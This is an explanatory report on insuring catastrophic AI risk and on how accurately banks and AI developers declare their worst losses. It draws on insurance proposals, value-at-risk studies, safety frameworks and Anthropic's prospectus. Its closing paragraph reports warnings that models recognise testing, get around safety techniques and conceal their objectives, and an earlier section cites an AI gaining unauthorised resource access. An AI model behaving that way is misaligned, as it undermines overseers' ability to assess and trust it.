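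The mutual's members would still be competitors, and may not want a rival's engineers looking at an unreleased model. They also share an interest in low premiums. If a worrying discovery were made about all large models, an outside insurer might raise the price, but the members could agree to play it down. The required financial rating offers some protection, but only if the rating agency can recognize risks that the members understate. Five members also do not spread the risk very widely, especially if they train similar models in similar ways.

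### Catastrophe bonds

Investors could take on some of the risk instead. A catastrophe bond pays high interest, but its holders lose some or all of their money if a specified disaster happens. Insurers mostly use these bonds for hurricanes and earthquakes. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes catastrophe bonds for AI developers.

Suppose investors buy $100 million of these bonds. A separate legal entity puts their money into safe assets, and the developer pays the investors $10 million to $14 million a year. If a catastrophe meets the conditions in the contract, the $100 million goes towards the damage. Because the money is set aside from the start, the payout does not depend on whether the developer survives.

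AI Frontiers gets the 10 to 14 percent by assuming that investors will lose 2 percent of their money in an average year and adding four to six times that amount to compensate them for uncertainty. Five developers paying $10 million a year each could support bonds worth roughly $350 million to $500 million. According to the article, the market could later grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion. But the 2 percent is a guess, and the rest of the calculation depends on it.

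Part of the payment would be a surcharge tied to a "Catastrophic Risk Index", compiled from independent safety tests and audits. The surcharge would fall as the developer's score improved, giving developers a reason to improve their precautions between bond issues. But the people compiling the index would not lose money if it was wrong, so this part of the price would lack the main advantage claimed for market prices. Investors could correct for a bad index only by demanding a different basic rate.

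The contract also has to define a catastrophe. Paying out only after a court awards damages would be accurate but slow. Paying out after a measurable event, such as an AI system gaining unauthorised access to more than a set amount of resources, would be faster but might release the money after an incident that did little harm. AI Frontiers suggests moving the money into escrow when such an event occurs and paying it out once a court confirms liability.

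Investors like hurricane bonds partly because hurricanes rarely affect the stock market. An AI catastrophe probably would, so bonds covering one would lose their value just as investors' technology shares fell. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, doubt that bonds can supply much of the cover, because bonds provide only about 0.5 percent of cyber cover and investors will buy them only after an expensive risk assessment.

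Bond and insurance prices can reflect how likely a loss is to reach the limit of coverage, but not how far it could exceed that limit, because investors and insurers don't pay for the excess. Suppose two developers each have a 1 percent chance of a disaster in a given year, one costing $2 billion and the other $200 billion. An insurer with a $2 billion limit expects to pay $20 million a year for either developer, so it has no reason to charge them different prices.

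### Trout's government indemnity

A fee based on the full size of the disaster would avoid this problem. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes that the government cover losses too large for private insurers and charge developers for it. Any developer training a model with more than a certain amount of compute would have to take part and pay a fee for each training run. A government agency would estimate how bad various disasters would be, and experts, including the developers, would estimate in a survey how likely they are.

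If the agency estimated the damage from a disaster at $50 billion and the survey estimate of its probability was 0.1 percent, a fee equal to the expected damage would be $50 million. Under a self-declared ceiling with a penalty rate of 10, a developer facing this risk would declare zero and set nothing aside. Under the indemnity, the developer would pay the fee even for a disaster that left nobody to compensate, in which case the fee would act as a tax on the risk.

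Honest answers are hard to get because nobody may ever find out whether 0.1 percent was right. Trout would use the Bayesian truth serum, a method Drazen Prelec published in 2004. Each expert gives an answer and predicts how the others will answer. The method rewards answers that are more common than the group predicted. An answer's score is the logarithm of the ratio of the share of people who gave it to the geometric average of the shares predicted for it. A second score rewards accurate predictions.

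This works because people's own evidence affects what they expect others to have seen. Suppose a new kind of model is equally likely to be dangerous or not. If it is dangerous, 60 percent of experts will have seen worrying evidence, compared with 20 percent if it is not. An expert who has seen such evidence thinks there is a 75 percent chance the model is dangerous and expects half of the experts to answer "high risk". An expert who has not seen it expects only a third to give that answer.

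If the model is in fact dangerous and everyone is honest, 60 percent answer "high risk", but the average prediction is about 43 percent. The answer is therefore surprisingly common and earns a positive score. These are the scores for both answers when everyone else is honest:

| Answer | Score if dangerous | Score if not dangerous | Average expected by an expert with worrying evidence | Average expected by an expert without it |
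|---|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | +0.34 | −0.59 | +0.11 | −0.28 |
| Low risk | −0.34 | +0.24 | −0.19 | +0.05 |

Each kind of expert expects a higher score from answering honestly. Neither kind has to know the truth, and the agency can pay them without waiting for a disaster.

Developers also have a reason to lie, because a low estimate reduces their fee. Trout would either make the rewards large enough to outweigh that saving or ignore a developer's answers when calculating that developer's fee. The second option would remove the reason to understate the risk, but a developer might then exaggerate it to raise its rivals' fees. Trout would also fine collusion, reward whistleblowers, and forbid participants to poll the experts shortly before the survey.

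Respondents do best by answering honestly only if they expect most others to do the same, so Trout wants independent experts to greatly outnumber the developers. But developers are worth asking because they know things outsiders do not. If three developers have seen alarming test results and 200 outside experts have not, what the developers know will barely change a simple average. The agency could give more weight to people with a record of high scores, though this would make the survey easier to manipulate. The method also rewards people for reporting what they believe, so the whole group could be honest and still be wrong. Trout acknowledges that the method needs more testing.

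### Nuclear power and the Price-Anderson Act

The closest precedent is American nuclear power. Electricity companies were reluctant to build reactors without insurance, and insurers would not cover a meltdown by themselves. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 made operators buy insurance, concentrated liability on them, and offered government support for losses beyond what private insurers would bear. Trout and colleagues give rounded figures for the present layers:

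| Layer | Approximate amount | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| First | $500 million | Insurers, through a pool called American Nuclear Insurers |
| Second | $13 billion | All the reactor operators together |
| Third | Anything above that | The government |

The operators pay for the second layer only after an accident, and its size changes with inflation and the number of reactors. If an accident did $4 billion of damage, the insurers would pay the first $500 million. If 95 reactors shared the rest equally, each reactor's operator would owe about $37 million. The Act caps liability at the top of the second layer. For a larger accident, it commits Congress to decide what further compensation is needed, but that commitment is weaker than a policy with a stated amount.

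The law requires the same cover from every large reactor, so operators do not declare their own worst case, and an operator that thinks its plant is unusually safe can't buy less. The market sets the price of the first layer. American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers who inspect each plant, and their findings can add a surcharge to the plant's premium. According to Trout, their ratings tend to agree with the nuclear regulator's reports and with a private safety index. By contrast, the government originally based its indemnity fee on a plant's maximum power output, so an operator could not reduce the fee by running the plant more carefully.

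Trout also argues that the insurers judged the danger better than the government did. Chernick and colleagues worked back from premiums in 1981 and found that insurers were assuming one serious accident in about 400 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). The estimate in the government's Rasmussen report was one in 20,000. A 1992 study by the nuclear regulator used records of actual events and produced an estimate closer to the insurers'.

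That gives some reason to trust people with money at stake, but a premium includes a margin for uncertainty, so a high one may reflect an insurer's caution rather than foresight. At one accident per 400 reactor-years, a fleet of 95 reactors would have a core-damage accident about every four years. American reactors had none in the four decades after Three Mile Island in 1979, although improvements made after that accident may partly explain this.

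The size of the first layer is a poor guide to how much damage the worst possible meltdown could do. Trout finds that, after adjusting for inflation, insurers offer not much more coverage today than in 1957, even though they have grown confident enough to pass less of the risk to other insurers. Congress built the structure around what insurers and operators could supply and left the remaining risk to the public.

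### The market in late 2026

AI developers can buy only a small fraction of the cover that these proposals assume. Munich Re, one of the world's largest reinsurers, sells a policy that covers up to $50 million for errors by AI models, according to *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal report published in Hindustan Times. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, told the Journal that the biggest developers would gladly pay for billions of dollars of cover, but that it "just doesn't exist on planet Earth". In 2025, OpenAI had only about $300 million of insurance for new AI risks and was considering setting aside investors' money to cover lawsuits, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*, which cites the Financial Times.

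Anthropic similarly warns investors in the prospectus it filed on October 26, 2026, that "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" may lack the capacity or expertise to provide enough cover for a catastrophic incident (National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*). Anthropic had little to gain from exaggerating this risk, although a prospectus has to list risks broadly.

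Insurers have begun excluding AI from ordinary business policies. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest applies to bodily injury, property damage and advertising injury. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* cites a review that found 2,369 such exclusions filed for general liability policies in 49 states by mid-2026.

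Insurers may not use every exclusion they file. AI Central's *The coverage gap* reports that AIG told a regulator it had no immediate plans to apply the exclusions it had requested. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, has said it will advise clients to leave insurers that impose such exclusions. Aon, another broker, estimates that more than 90 percent of insured AI risk is still in policies that neither mention nor exclude it. Insurers cannot have priced a risk they have not noticed, so most of today's cover provides no outside judgement of AI.

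Policies written specifically for AI can be narrow too. Bloomberg Law describes some that cover only a listed model used for its stated purpose, and others that exclude systems if the customer cannot explain how they work. Anthropic says developers cannot fully control any given output of their models, so a frontier developer might struggle to claim under a policy with that exclusion.

### Missing data, correlated losses and exclusions

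Insurers normally set prices from records of past losses. For AI, those records include no catastrophes and quickly go out of date. Trout and colleagues note that the length of the tasks AI agents can complete doubles about every four months, so a year-old claim may involve a much less capable system.

Their answer is to base prices on tests of the system, on its safeguards and on where the customer uses it. Trout adds in his 2025 article that even a crude price can help. A premium that rises with the scale of a developer's operations makes reckless expansion more expensive, though it does not reward careful work. An insurer that can't tell a good developer from a bad one can still require both to adopt the same safeguard.

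The record of other insurers is mixed. In 2017, the NotPetya cyberattack cost insurers about $3 billion, yet American cyber insurers paid out only 32.4 percent of their premiums in claims that year. But before September 11, 2001, insurers covered terrorism in ordinary commercial policies at no extra charge. The attacks cost them $32.5 billion, and the price of each dollar of cover at Chicago's O'Hare Airport rose more than 275-fold.

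Trout concludes that insurers price the dangers they recognise fairly well, even with little data, but fail with those they have not thought of. Compulsory cover would at least force them to think about AI catastrophes. But the cyber insurers did well partly because they excluded catastrophes or limited payouts for them, so their results are weaker evidence about extreme losses than they appear.

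Correlation between claims is a more basic problem, because it would remain even if insurers knew the exact probability of each claim. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 companies for $1 million each, and each has a 1 percent chance of a claim. If the claims are independent, the insurer expects to pay $100 million and will hardly ever pay more than $130 million. If one faulty model could affect all the companies at once, the average is still $100 million, but the insurer has a 1 percent chance of paying $10 billion. Three providers supply the models for over 80 percent of business deployments, according to Trout and colleagues. Aon's Kevin Kalinich has said the industry could absorb a single $400 million loss but not 1,000 or 10,000 linked claims, according to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*.

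The usual reply is to make the developer solely liable for certain catastrophes, as the law does with nuclear operators. One policy with one limit would then replace thousands of overlapping ones, and insurers would know the most they could lose. This would make the risk easier to insure but would not reduce the damage. Victims would recover nothing above the limit unless the developer, its rivals or the government paid.

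Insurers protect themselves from catastrophes by excluding them. According to Trout, existing policies almost certainly exclude acts of war, radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure, which are among the disasters a risk ceiling is meant for. A law could forbid these exclusions, but insurers might then refuse to sell the policy, which would force developers to stop work. To avoid that, Trout relies on a mutual or a compulsory pool to supply the cover.

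Trout doubts that any company now has more than $20 billion of commercial cover in total, and Trout and colleagues consider a loss above $50 billion practically uninsurable by ordinary private markets. *Reinsuring AI* (2025) proposes that the federal government reinsure the extreme losses, above a layer of compulsory private insurance and an industry pool. If the government did this for free, it would create moral hazard of its own, and some evidence suggests that its free support for terrorism insurance has done so. To charge a sensible fee, it would have to estimate losses that no insurer had agreed to bear.

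## How accurately banks, insurers and oil companies have judged their own worst losses

The one known trial of pre-commitment ran from October 1996 to September 1997. Ten large banks took part, including Citicorp, Chase Manhattan, J.P. Morgan, Fuji Bank and Swiss Bank Corporation. *Pilot Exercise* (Considine, 1998) presents the banks' own report on the trial. Before each of the four quarters, every bank told its main supervisor how much capital it was committing against trading losses. At the end of the quarter, it reported its trading profit or loss. The banks assumed that the only penalty for losing more than they had committed would be having to disclose it.

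### The pilot and Parkinson's reply

To choose a figure, the banks used statistical models to forecast the next three months. They then asked experienced traders whether the forecasts made sense and took the result to the chairman, according to American Banker's *Precommitment System For Market-Risk Capital Said to Succeed*. Considine told the newspaper that the banks had been conservative because they did not want competitors or their regulator to see them use up their capital.

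Even so, most commitments were well below what the banks thought the Basel Committee's rule would require. A bank could be cautious by its own standards and still commit less than three times its VaR. The banks saw their lower commitments as evidence that the multiplier of three was too high. Outsiders could not check how each bank's commitment compared with its Basel requirement, because the Clearing House had dropped its plan to publish one as a share of the other. The comparison was impractical because the banks had received approval at different times to use their own models.

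The published results give each bank's quarterly trading profit as a multiple of its commitment, ranging from 0.42 to 6.60. A bank that had committed $100 million would have made $42 million in the quarter at the lowest multiple and $660 million at the highest. Profit was larger than the commitment in 26 of the 40 results, and no bank lost money in any quarter.

The banks concluded that pre-commitment was viable and should replace the existing rule. Parkinson replied that although no bank had breached its commitment, none would have breached a commitment of zero either. He accepted that the pilot had shown banks had procedures for deciding how much capital to hold against trading losses, but it could not show that the amounts were large enough.

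A few losses would not have settled the question either, because ten banks over four quarters produce only 40 quarterly results, as many as one bank produces in ten years. Fewer of those results would be independent if the banks tended to do well or badly at the same time.

The definition of profit also made breaches less likely, because it included brokerage fees, interest and the margins that dealers earn on trades with customers. If a bank earned $150 million a quarter from its customers and committed $100 million, its own positions could lose $250 million before it breached the commitment. Differences in customer business may partly explain why bank 9's multiple was seven to twelve times bank 4's. The banks also pointed to differences in their appetite for risk and in their views of what capital was for. A supervisor could not have told from the multiples alone whether bank 9 was overconfident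 or had a lot of steady customer business.

The banks acknowledged that markets had been fairly calm and trading generally profitable during the pilot. Markets became unsettled in October 1997, the month after it ended, but the banks said this would not have led them to change their methods.

### Why accuracy is hard to test

Supervisors have much more data on daily VaR than on quarterly commitments, but a year of it is still too little to judge a bank's estimate reliably. A bank whose losses exceed its estimate five times a year on average, twice as often as they should, has a 44 percent chance of staying in the green zone of the Basel backtest.

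More data would help supervisors catch banks that underestimate their losses. With a threshold of six exceptions in a year, supervisors would wrongly suspect about 4 percent of accurate banks and miss 62 percent of those whose estimates fail twice as often as they should. With four years of data and a threshold of 16, they would wrongly suspect about 5 percent and miss about 15 percent. But a bank changes its positions daily and may revise its model several times in four years, so supervisors might be judging a model the bank no longer uses.

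A simple count of exceptions also leaves out their timing. Three exceptions spread over a year may be bad luck, but three in the same week suggest that the model does not reflect a change in the market. Lopez's *Regulatory Evaluation of Value-at-Risk Models* describes three tests that regulators can use. The binomial method counts exceptions, and the interval forecast method can also detect clusters of them. The distribution forecast method compares the whole range of predicted results with what happened, so it uses data from ordinary days too.

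None of these tests is much help in judging losses far larger than any the bank has experienced. Parkinson noted that a bank could pass its backtest and then suffer severe losses from price movements more extreme than its VaR covered. Conversely, a bank with poor estimates might be fairly safe if it could sell its positions quickly.

Banks can also test their estimates against the wrong figures. VaR estimates how much a bank could lose on the positions it holds at the end of the day. In *The Pernicious Effects of Contaminated Data in Risk Management*, Frésard, Pérignon and Wilhelmsson find that most banks test it against profits that include fees and trading during the day. Suppose a bank with a VaR of $10 million loses $11 million on its positions and earns $2 million in fees. It records a loss of $9 million, which is below its VaR and so doesn't count as an exception. They also find that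 this practice can lead supervisors to accept faulty models and can significantly reduce the capital a bank has to hold.

Insurers' one-in-200-year loss estimates under Solvency II are harder to test than banks'. An insurer with an accurate estimate has a 90 percent chance of going 20 years without a loss that exceeds it. If the true risk is three times as high, the chance is still 74 percent. A supervisor could pool the records of 100 insurers and would expect 10 such losses in 20 years if the estimates were accurate, or 30 if the true risk were three times as high. But one disaster could hit dozens of insurers in the same year, so the pooled record would be weaker evidence than 100 independent records.

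An oil company has nothing to compare with its estimate of the largest possible spill from a well unless a well blows out. If it declares a maximum of 50,000 barrels a day and a blowout releases 20,000 a day, the maximum might still be too low for another well. Only a spill of more than 50,000 barrels a day would prove the company wrong. The daily figure also leaves out how long the company would take to stop the flow. At 50,000 barrels a day, a spill would reach 500,000 barrels in ten days and 4 million in eighty. An AI developer that declared only the damage its model could do in a day would likewise leave out how long it would take to stop the damage.

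### Estimates in calm markets and in crises

Economists have learned a good deal about banks by comparing daily or quarterly results from several at once. Berkowitz and O'Brien (2001), in *How Accurate are Value-at-Risk Models at Commercial Banks?*, used confidential data from six large American banks. Pérignon, Deng and Wang (2008), in *Do banks overstate their Value-at-Risk?*, extracted daily figures for Canada's six largest banks from their annual reports. O'Brien and Szerszen (2014), in *An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk*, followed five large American banks into the financial crisis, which they date from June 2007.

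Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, collected 497 quarterly observations from the public filings of 16 American, Canadian and European banks. Chen and Zheng, in *Evaluating Value at Risk Models at Canadian Commercial Banks*, a student research paper, covers five Canadian banks during the crisis. All these estimates were at 99 percent, so losses should have exceeded them on 1 percent of days:

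| Study | Banks and period | Share of days on which the loss exceeded VaR |
|---|---|---|
| Berkowitz and O'Brien | Six American, January 1998 to March 2000 | Less than 0.5% |
| Pérignon and colleagues | Six Canadian, 1999 to 2005 | 0.03% (2 days instead of 74) |
| O'Brien and Szerszen | Five American, before June 2007 | Close to zero at most banks |
| O'Brien and Szerszen | The same banks from June 2007 | 2.7% to 10% |
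| Begley and colleagues | 16 banks, 2002 to 2006 | About 0.1% |
| Begley and colleagues | 2007 to 2009 | About 2.4% |
| Begley and colleagues | 2010 to 2013 | About 0.2% |
| Chen and Zheng | Five Canadian, financial crisis | 1.1% (47 days instead of 43) |

Banks generally overstated their risk in calm markets and understated it in the crisis. On average, the Canadian banks' estimates were about right in the crisis, perhaps because their earlier estimates had been cautious. But Chen and Zheng found that results differed from bank to bank.

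A regulator who looks only at a long-run average can miss both errors and conclude that the models work. Over the whole period that O'Brien and Szerszen studied, four of the five banks had a breach rate statistically consistent with 1 percent, because they had too few breaches before the crisis and too many during it, and the two roughly cancelled out.

The earlier American study found the same clustering on a smaller scale. Almost all the breaches happened between August and October 1998, after Russia defaulted on its debt. The breaches were also large. When losses exceeded the VaR, they averaged about twice the VaR at two banks and more than four times the VaR at another.

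### Why banks overstate their risk

Part of the overstatement arises because banks' reported profits include fees and interest, which offset some trading losses. Pérignon and colleagues also blame extreme caution and the way banks add up risks from different departments. Suppose two trading desks each have a VaR of $10 million. If their results are independent and follow a bell curve, their combined VaR is about $14 million, because they seldom have their worst days at the same time. A bank that adds the two figures reports $20 million and overstates its risk by about 40 percent. The Canadian banks overstated their risk by 19 to 79 percent.

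Supervisors also encourage caution. Manganelli (2001), in *Comments on "How Accurate are Value-at-Risk Models at Commercial Banks?"*, points out that they penalise banks only for estimates that are too low. A risk manager who overestimates losses makes the bank hold some extra capital, but one who underestimates them may attract an investigation. The banks in the pilot had a similar reason to be cautious, because their chairmen had approved the commitments and a breach would have embarrassed them.

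Overstating risk makes banks hold capital they could use elsewhere, and it can hide a model's failure to respond to changing conditions. If a bank's VaR is twice as high as it should be, the true risk can double before breaches become more frequent than expected. Before the crisis, the average VaR of the banks in O'Brien and Szerszen's study was about twice the loss it was supposed to match. During the crisis, it was 40 to 70 percent of that loss at three of the banks and less than 30 percent at the other two.

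### Why their estimates adjust slowly

The usual way of calculating VaR helps to explain the change. Three of the five banks used historical simulation, in which a bank works out what its present positions would have gained or lost on each day of a past period. Its VaR is the amount that its losses would have exceeded on only 1 percent of those days. The banks used between one and five years of market data, about three on average, and the data were typically about a month out of date.

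Three years contain about 750 trading days. If markets suddenly became three times as volatile, an accurate VaR would triple at once. After a month, however, only about 21 of the 750 days would reflect the new conditions. If results follow a bell curve, the bank's VaR would have risen by about 12 percent, and losses would have exceeded it on roughly one day in five that month.

Banks had better information than any outsider about what they owned, but their own risk estimates still rose less in 1998 than those of a model without that information. Berkowitz and O'Brien compared the banks' estimates with those of GARCH, a standard statistical model that uses the size of recent gains and losses to forecast how much tomorrow's result might vary. The model used only each bank's past profits and losses, not its current positions. From August to October 1998, its VaR was 80 to 250 percent higher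 than in the previous three months at four of the five banks that had breaches. The banks' own estimates ranged from 20 percent lower to 30 percent higher.

Over the full period, the simple model's VaRs were also lower on average than the banks' own, and total losses beyond them were no larger. This counts against the argument that a firm should set its own ceiling because it knows its risks best. A bank may know every position it holds and still assume that next month will resemble the last three years.

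The three banks with better records in O'Brien and Szerszen's data could tell to some extent when their risk was rising, but they set their VaRs too low. They tended to report higher VaRs before days with larger gains or losses, even in the crisis. They did this better than the GARCH model, which overreacted to single bad days. The other two banks barely adjusted their VaRs, and one of them had losses beyond its VaR on about 10 percent of days.

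### Banks short of capital

Slow models cannot explain all the understatement. Begley and colleagues asked whether banks also understated their risk when they had the most to gain. A bank with little capital saves money by reporting a low VaR today, and any penalty for too many breaches comes later. By then the bank may have recovered, or it may have avoided breaches by luck.

The study compared each bank with its own record at other times and with other banks in the same quarter, which removes the effects of consistently poor models and of crises that hit every bank. When a bank's ratio of equity to assets was lower by one standard deviation, a typical amount of variation, it had 1.17 more breaches in the following quarter. The average was 0.54 breaches per quarter.

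Bigger risks alone would not produce this result, because a bank that doubles its positions should also double its VaR, and its losses should still exceed that figure on 1 percent of days. Begley and colleagues also found that when banks had less capital, their reported VaR responded less to recent market volatility, which suggests that they used their discretion over assumptions to keep the figure down. The link between low capital and breaches was stronger at banks with large trading businesses, after a fall in a bank's share price, and when the financial system was under stress.

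Banks that lost capital in the crisis may also have had the worst models. To address this, the economists compared banks just above and just below five exceptions in the past year, the point at which the Basel backtest moves a bank from the green zone to the yellow. A bank that has crossed the line already bears much of the burden of extra supervision, so it has less reason to avoid another exception. Banks just above the line had almost five times as many exceptions in the next quarter as those just below it. This supports the economists' explanation but does not fully rule out bad models, because a bank with five exceptions may simply have a somewhat worse model than a bank with four, and in a crisis a faulty model can fail repeatedly before anyone fixes it.

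The savings were large enough to matter. In 2008, the VaR figures of the banks in the sample implied an average capital requirement for trading of about $1.7 billion, roughly half of their dividends. The highest requirement at any bank was about $4.6 billion. For comparison, JPMorgan lost about $6.2 billion in the "London Whale" trading scandal of 2012.

Fricke and Pauly (2012), in *Evaluation of the Basel VaR-based market risk charge*, also conclude that the backtest gave banks too little incentive to choose a reliable model. Under pre-commitment, a shortage of capital would affect the declared ceiling too. A bank with a capital cost of 2 percent a quarter and a penalty rate of 2 would choose a ceiling, say $100 million, that it has a 1 percent chance of breaching. If its capital cost rises to 6 percent, its best choice is a ceiling with a 3 percent chance of a breach. If its results follow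 a bell curve, that lowers the ceiling to about $81 million, although its positions are just as risky as before. A regulator unaware of the higher capital cost might think the bank had become safer.

### Loan estimates that set the capital requirement

Banks' estimates of loan risk provide better evidence about incentives, because several banks often assess the same borrower. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) studies German lending after 2007, when new rules let banks calculate their required capital from their own estimates of a borrower's probability of default. A higher estimate meant the bank needed more capital. Of the 1,603 banks in the data, 45 large ones chose this method.

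Supervisors approved the models one group of loans at a time, so a company might have loans from two banks that both estimated its chance of defaulting within a year, while only one bank's estimate affected that bank's capital requirement. For the same company in the same year, the estimates that affected capital were 22 to 29 percent lower. If a bank whose estimate did not affect its capital put the chance of default at 0.38 percent, a bank whose estimate did would typically have put it at 0.27 to 0.30 percent. That difference reduced the required capital for a typical loan by 12.5 to 17.5 percent.

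The lower estimates were also less accurate. If the banks had used actual default rates, they would have needed €34.7 billion more capital for these loans, an increase of 76 percent. The same banks did not underestimate the risk of loans still under the old rules. They also charged higher interest on the loans for which they reported lower risk, which suggests that their lending staff knew the risk was higher than the official estimates.

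Behn and colleagues found that the estimated probability of default did not change significantly when an existing loan moved to the new rules, and they do not accuse the banks of outright fraud. The largest errors were in loans made after the reform. Once a model determines how much capital a loan requires, a bank has a reason to lend more where the model makes borrowers look safe, and little reason to correct the model. The gap between required capital and actual losses was wider where the rules gave banks more discretion.

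American data show a similar pattern. Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, compared the risk estimates that 15 banks gave between 2010 and 2013 for 14,870 syndicated loans, in which several banks lend to one company on the same contract. Banks with less capital tended to report a lower probability of default for the same loan. The gap between high-capital and low-capital banks was as much as one percentage point, which could raise a typical loan portfolio's main capital ratio by up to a third.

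Optimism alone doesn't seem to explain why banks with little capital reported lower risk. The link remained when Plosser and Santos compared each bank with itself over time, and it was stronger for loans to private companies, about which outsiders know less. These banks' estimates also explained the interest rates on the loans they arranged less well. A bank that believes the risk is low should charge less, so this is consistent with banks leaving information out of their reported figures that they used to set rates.

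Honest banks can disagree widely about a borrower, even when they all have years of data on similar companies. Firestone and Rezende (2013), in *Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent?*, found large differences in the default probabilities that nine big American banks gave for the same loans, but only a few banks were consistently high or low.

### What declared figures reveal about a firm

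Self-reported figures seem more useful for tracking one bank over time than for comparing it with others. Hirtle (2003), in *What Market Risk Capital Reporting Tells Us about Bank Risk*, examined 215 quarterly reports from 27 American banking groups between 1998 and 2001. When a group's capital requirement for trading rose, its trading results tended to become more variable afterwards. But differences in the requirement between groups added little information about their relative risk beyond what the size of their trading accounts already showed.

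Even this signal could be slow in a crisis. Sixteen groups reported a requirement for both the second and third quarters of 1998, as the Russian default disrupted markets. At nine of them, trading's share of total required capital fell or stayed about the same.

A regulator would therefore have to be careful when comparing two AI developers' ceilings, because a gap between $1 billion and $3 billion might come from different methods, costs of capital or attitudes to risk. If one developer raised its own ceiling from $1 billion to $3 billion, that would be better evidence of a change in its models or in what it knew about them. An unchanged ceiling would be much weaker evidence that the risk had not changed, as the banks' estimates in 1998 and 2007 show.

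## How well AI developers can judge the harm their models could do

Banks misjudged their trading losses even though they had daily results to learn from. AI developers have no such record, and as of early December 2026 none of them appears to have published an estimate of the largest harm its models could do, in money or lives. They do publish a good deal about risk in safety frameworks, reports that accompany new models and, in Anthropic's case, a prospectus for investors.

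### What developers declare now

A safety framework sets out in advance what a developer will do as its models become more dangerous. METR found in its comparison of twelve frameworks, updated in December 2025, that all of them promised safeguards for released models and nine set capability thresholds. Nine gave conditions for calling off a release, and eight for stopping development. Only seven stated an intention to test models in ways that bring out their full abilities. Without such testing, a developer may conclude that a model is below a threshold only because the tests missed some of what it can do.

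Developers mostly define these thresholds by how much a model would help someone cause harm. One threshold in the Anthropic policy that METR examined is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI compares the help a novice would get from a model with the help they would get from tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind refers to additional expected harm "at severe scale", which comes closer to describing the amount of damage but gives no number. None of these definitions covers how many people would try to misuse the model.

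OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines "severe harm" as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI uses these figures to decide which risks deserve the most attention, but does not promise to keep harm below them. An accident that did $50 billion of damage would not count as severe, although OpenAI states that its safeguards address many smaller harms too.

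When a developer releases a model, it usually publishes a system card, a report on the tests it ran. For each danger, the developer normally states in it whether the model has reached a threshold. In September 2026, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, meets the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. Given suitable tools and access, the model can find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without a human directing each stage. A reader can't tell from this verdict whether an attack would cause $10 million or $100 billion in damage.

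InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) describes a later proposal by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, for all developers to share limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before a model passed each limit. The limits would be based partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. A model with a perplexity of 4 is as uncertain as if it had to choose among four equally likely pieces, so a lower perplexity means better prediction.

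Perplexity is precise but hard to compare between laboratories, as Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledges. One reason is that models divide text into pieces of different sizes. Suppose two models assign the same probability to a page, but one divides it into 100 pieces and the other into 150. If the first has a perplexity of 4.5, the second has a perplexity of 2.7, although it predicts the page no better. Pachocki also accepts that perplexity misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. The values OpenAI has published come from its internal code, and outsiders cannot verify them. Even with a perfect measure, a regulator would have to work out how much damage a model with a given perplexity could do.

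### Warnings to investors

In September 2026, Reuters reviewed a draft of Anthropic's IPO prospectus. About 80 of the 261 pages in its main body dealt with risks, according to CNA's *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing*. In the version published on October 26, risks took up 93 of 335 pages, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) puts the risk section at about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 for Meta's. Both the draft and the published version warn that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

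Few companies, if any, have given investors a graver warning than Anthropic's, but it would not work as a risk ceiling. It contains no figure, period or probability, so no outcome could show that Anthropic had set the ceiling too low.

A prospectus and a declared ceiling also create different incentives. A company that leaves a danger out of its prospectus may face lawsuits from investors if the danger becomes real, while adding another warning costs it very little. Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings, says in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks. Anthropic's warnings do not seem to have put many investors off, since its shares rose by more than 34 percent on their first day of trading, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. But every extra billion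 dollars in a declared ceiling would cost the developer money, so it would have a reason to leave dangers out. The prospectus is therefore useful evidence of which dangers Anthropic recognises, but weak evidence of how large it would declare them to be if it had to hold capital against them.

In *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, Nolan (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 percent. Nolan gives no time period. If the chance were 10 percent over ten years, it would be about 1 percent a year, and a ceiling with less than a 1 percent yearly chance of a breach would have to be high enough to include everyone's death. The estimate covers AI in general, so nobody can tell from it how much of the risk comes from Anthropic's own models.

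Anthropic's comments about its own tests are more useful to a regulator. In the draft prospectus, it states that models' awareness of being tested "creates a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". Some abilities may emerge during training and go unnoticed until after release, according to a passage quoted in The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*. Nolan also reports a warning that models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives. Anthropic says its ability to measure how closely their behaviour matches its intentions "may decline as a result". It is therefore warning that it may come to know less about its models' risks, whereas a bank that keeps the same business gathers more evidence about its risks every year.

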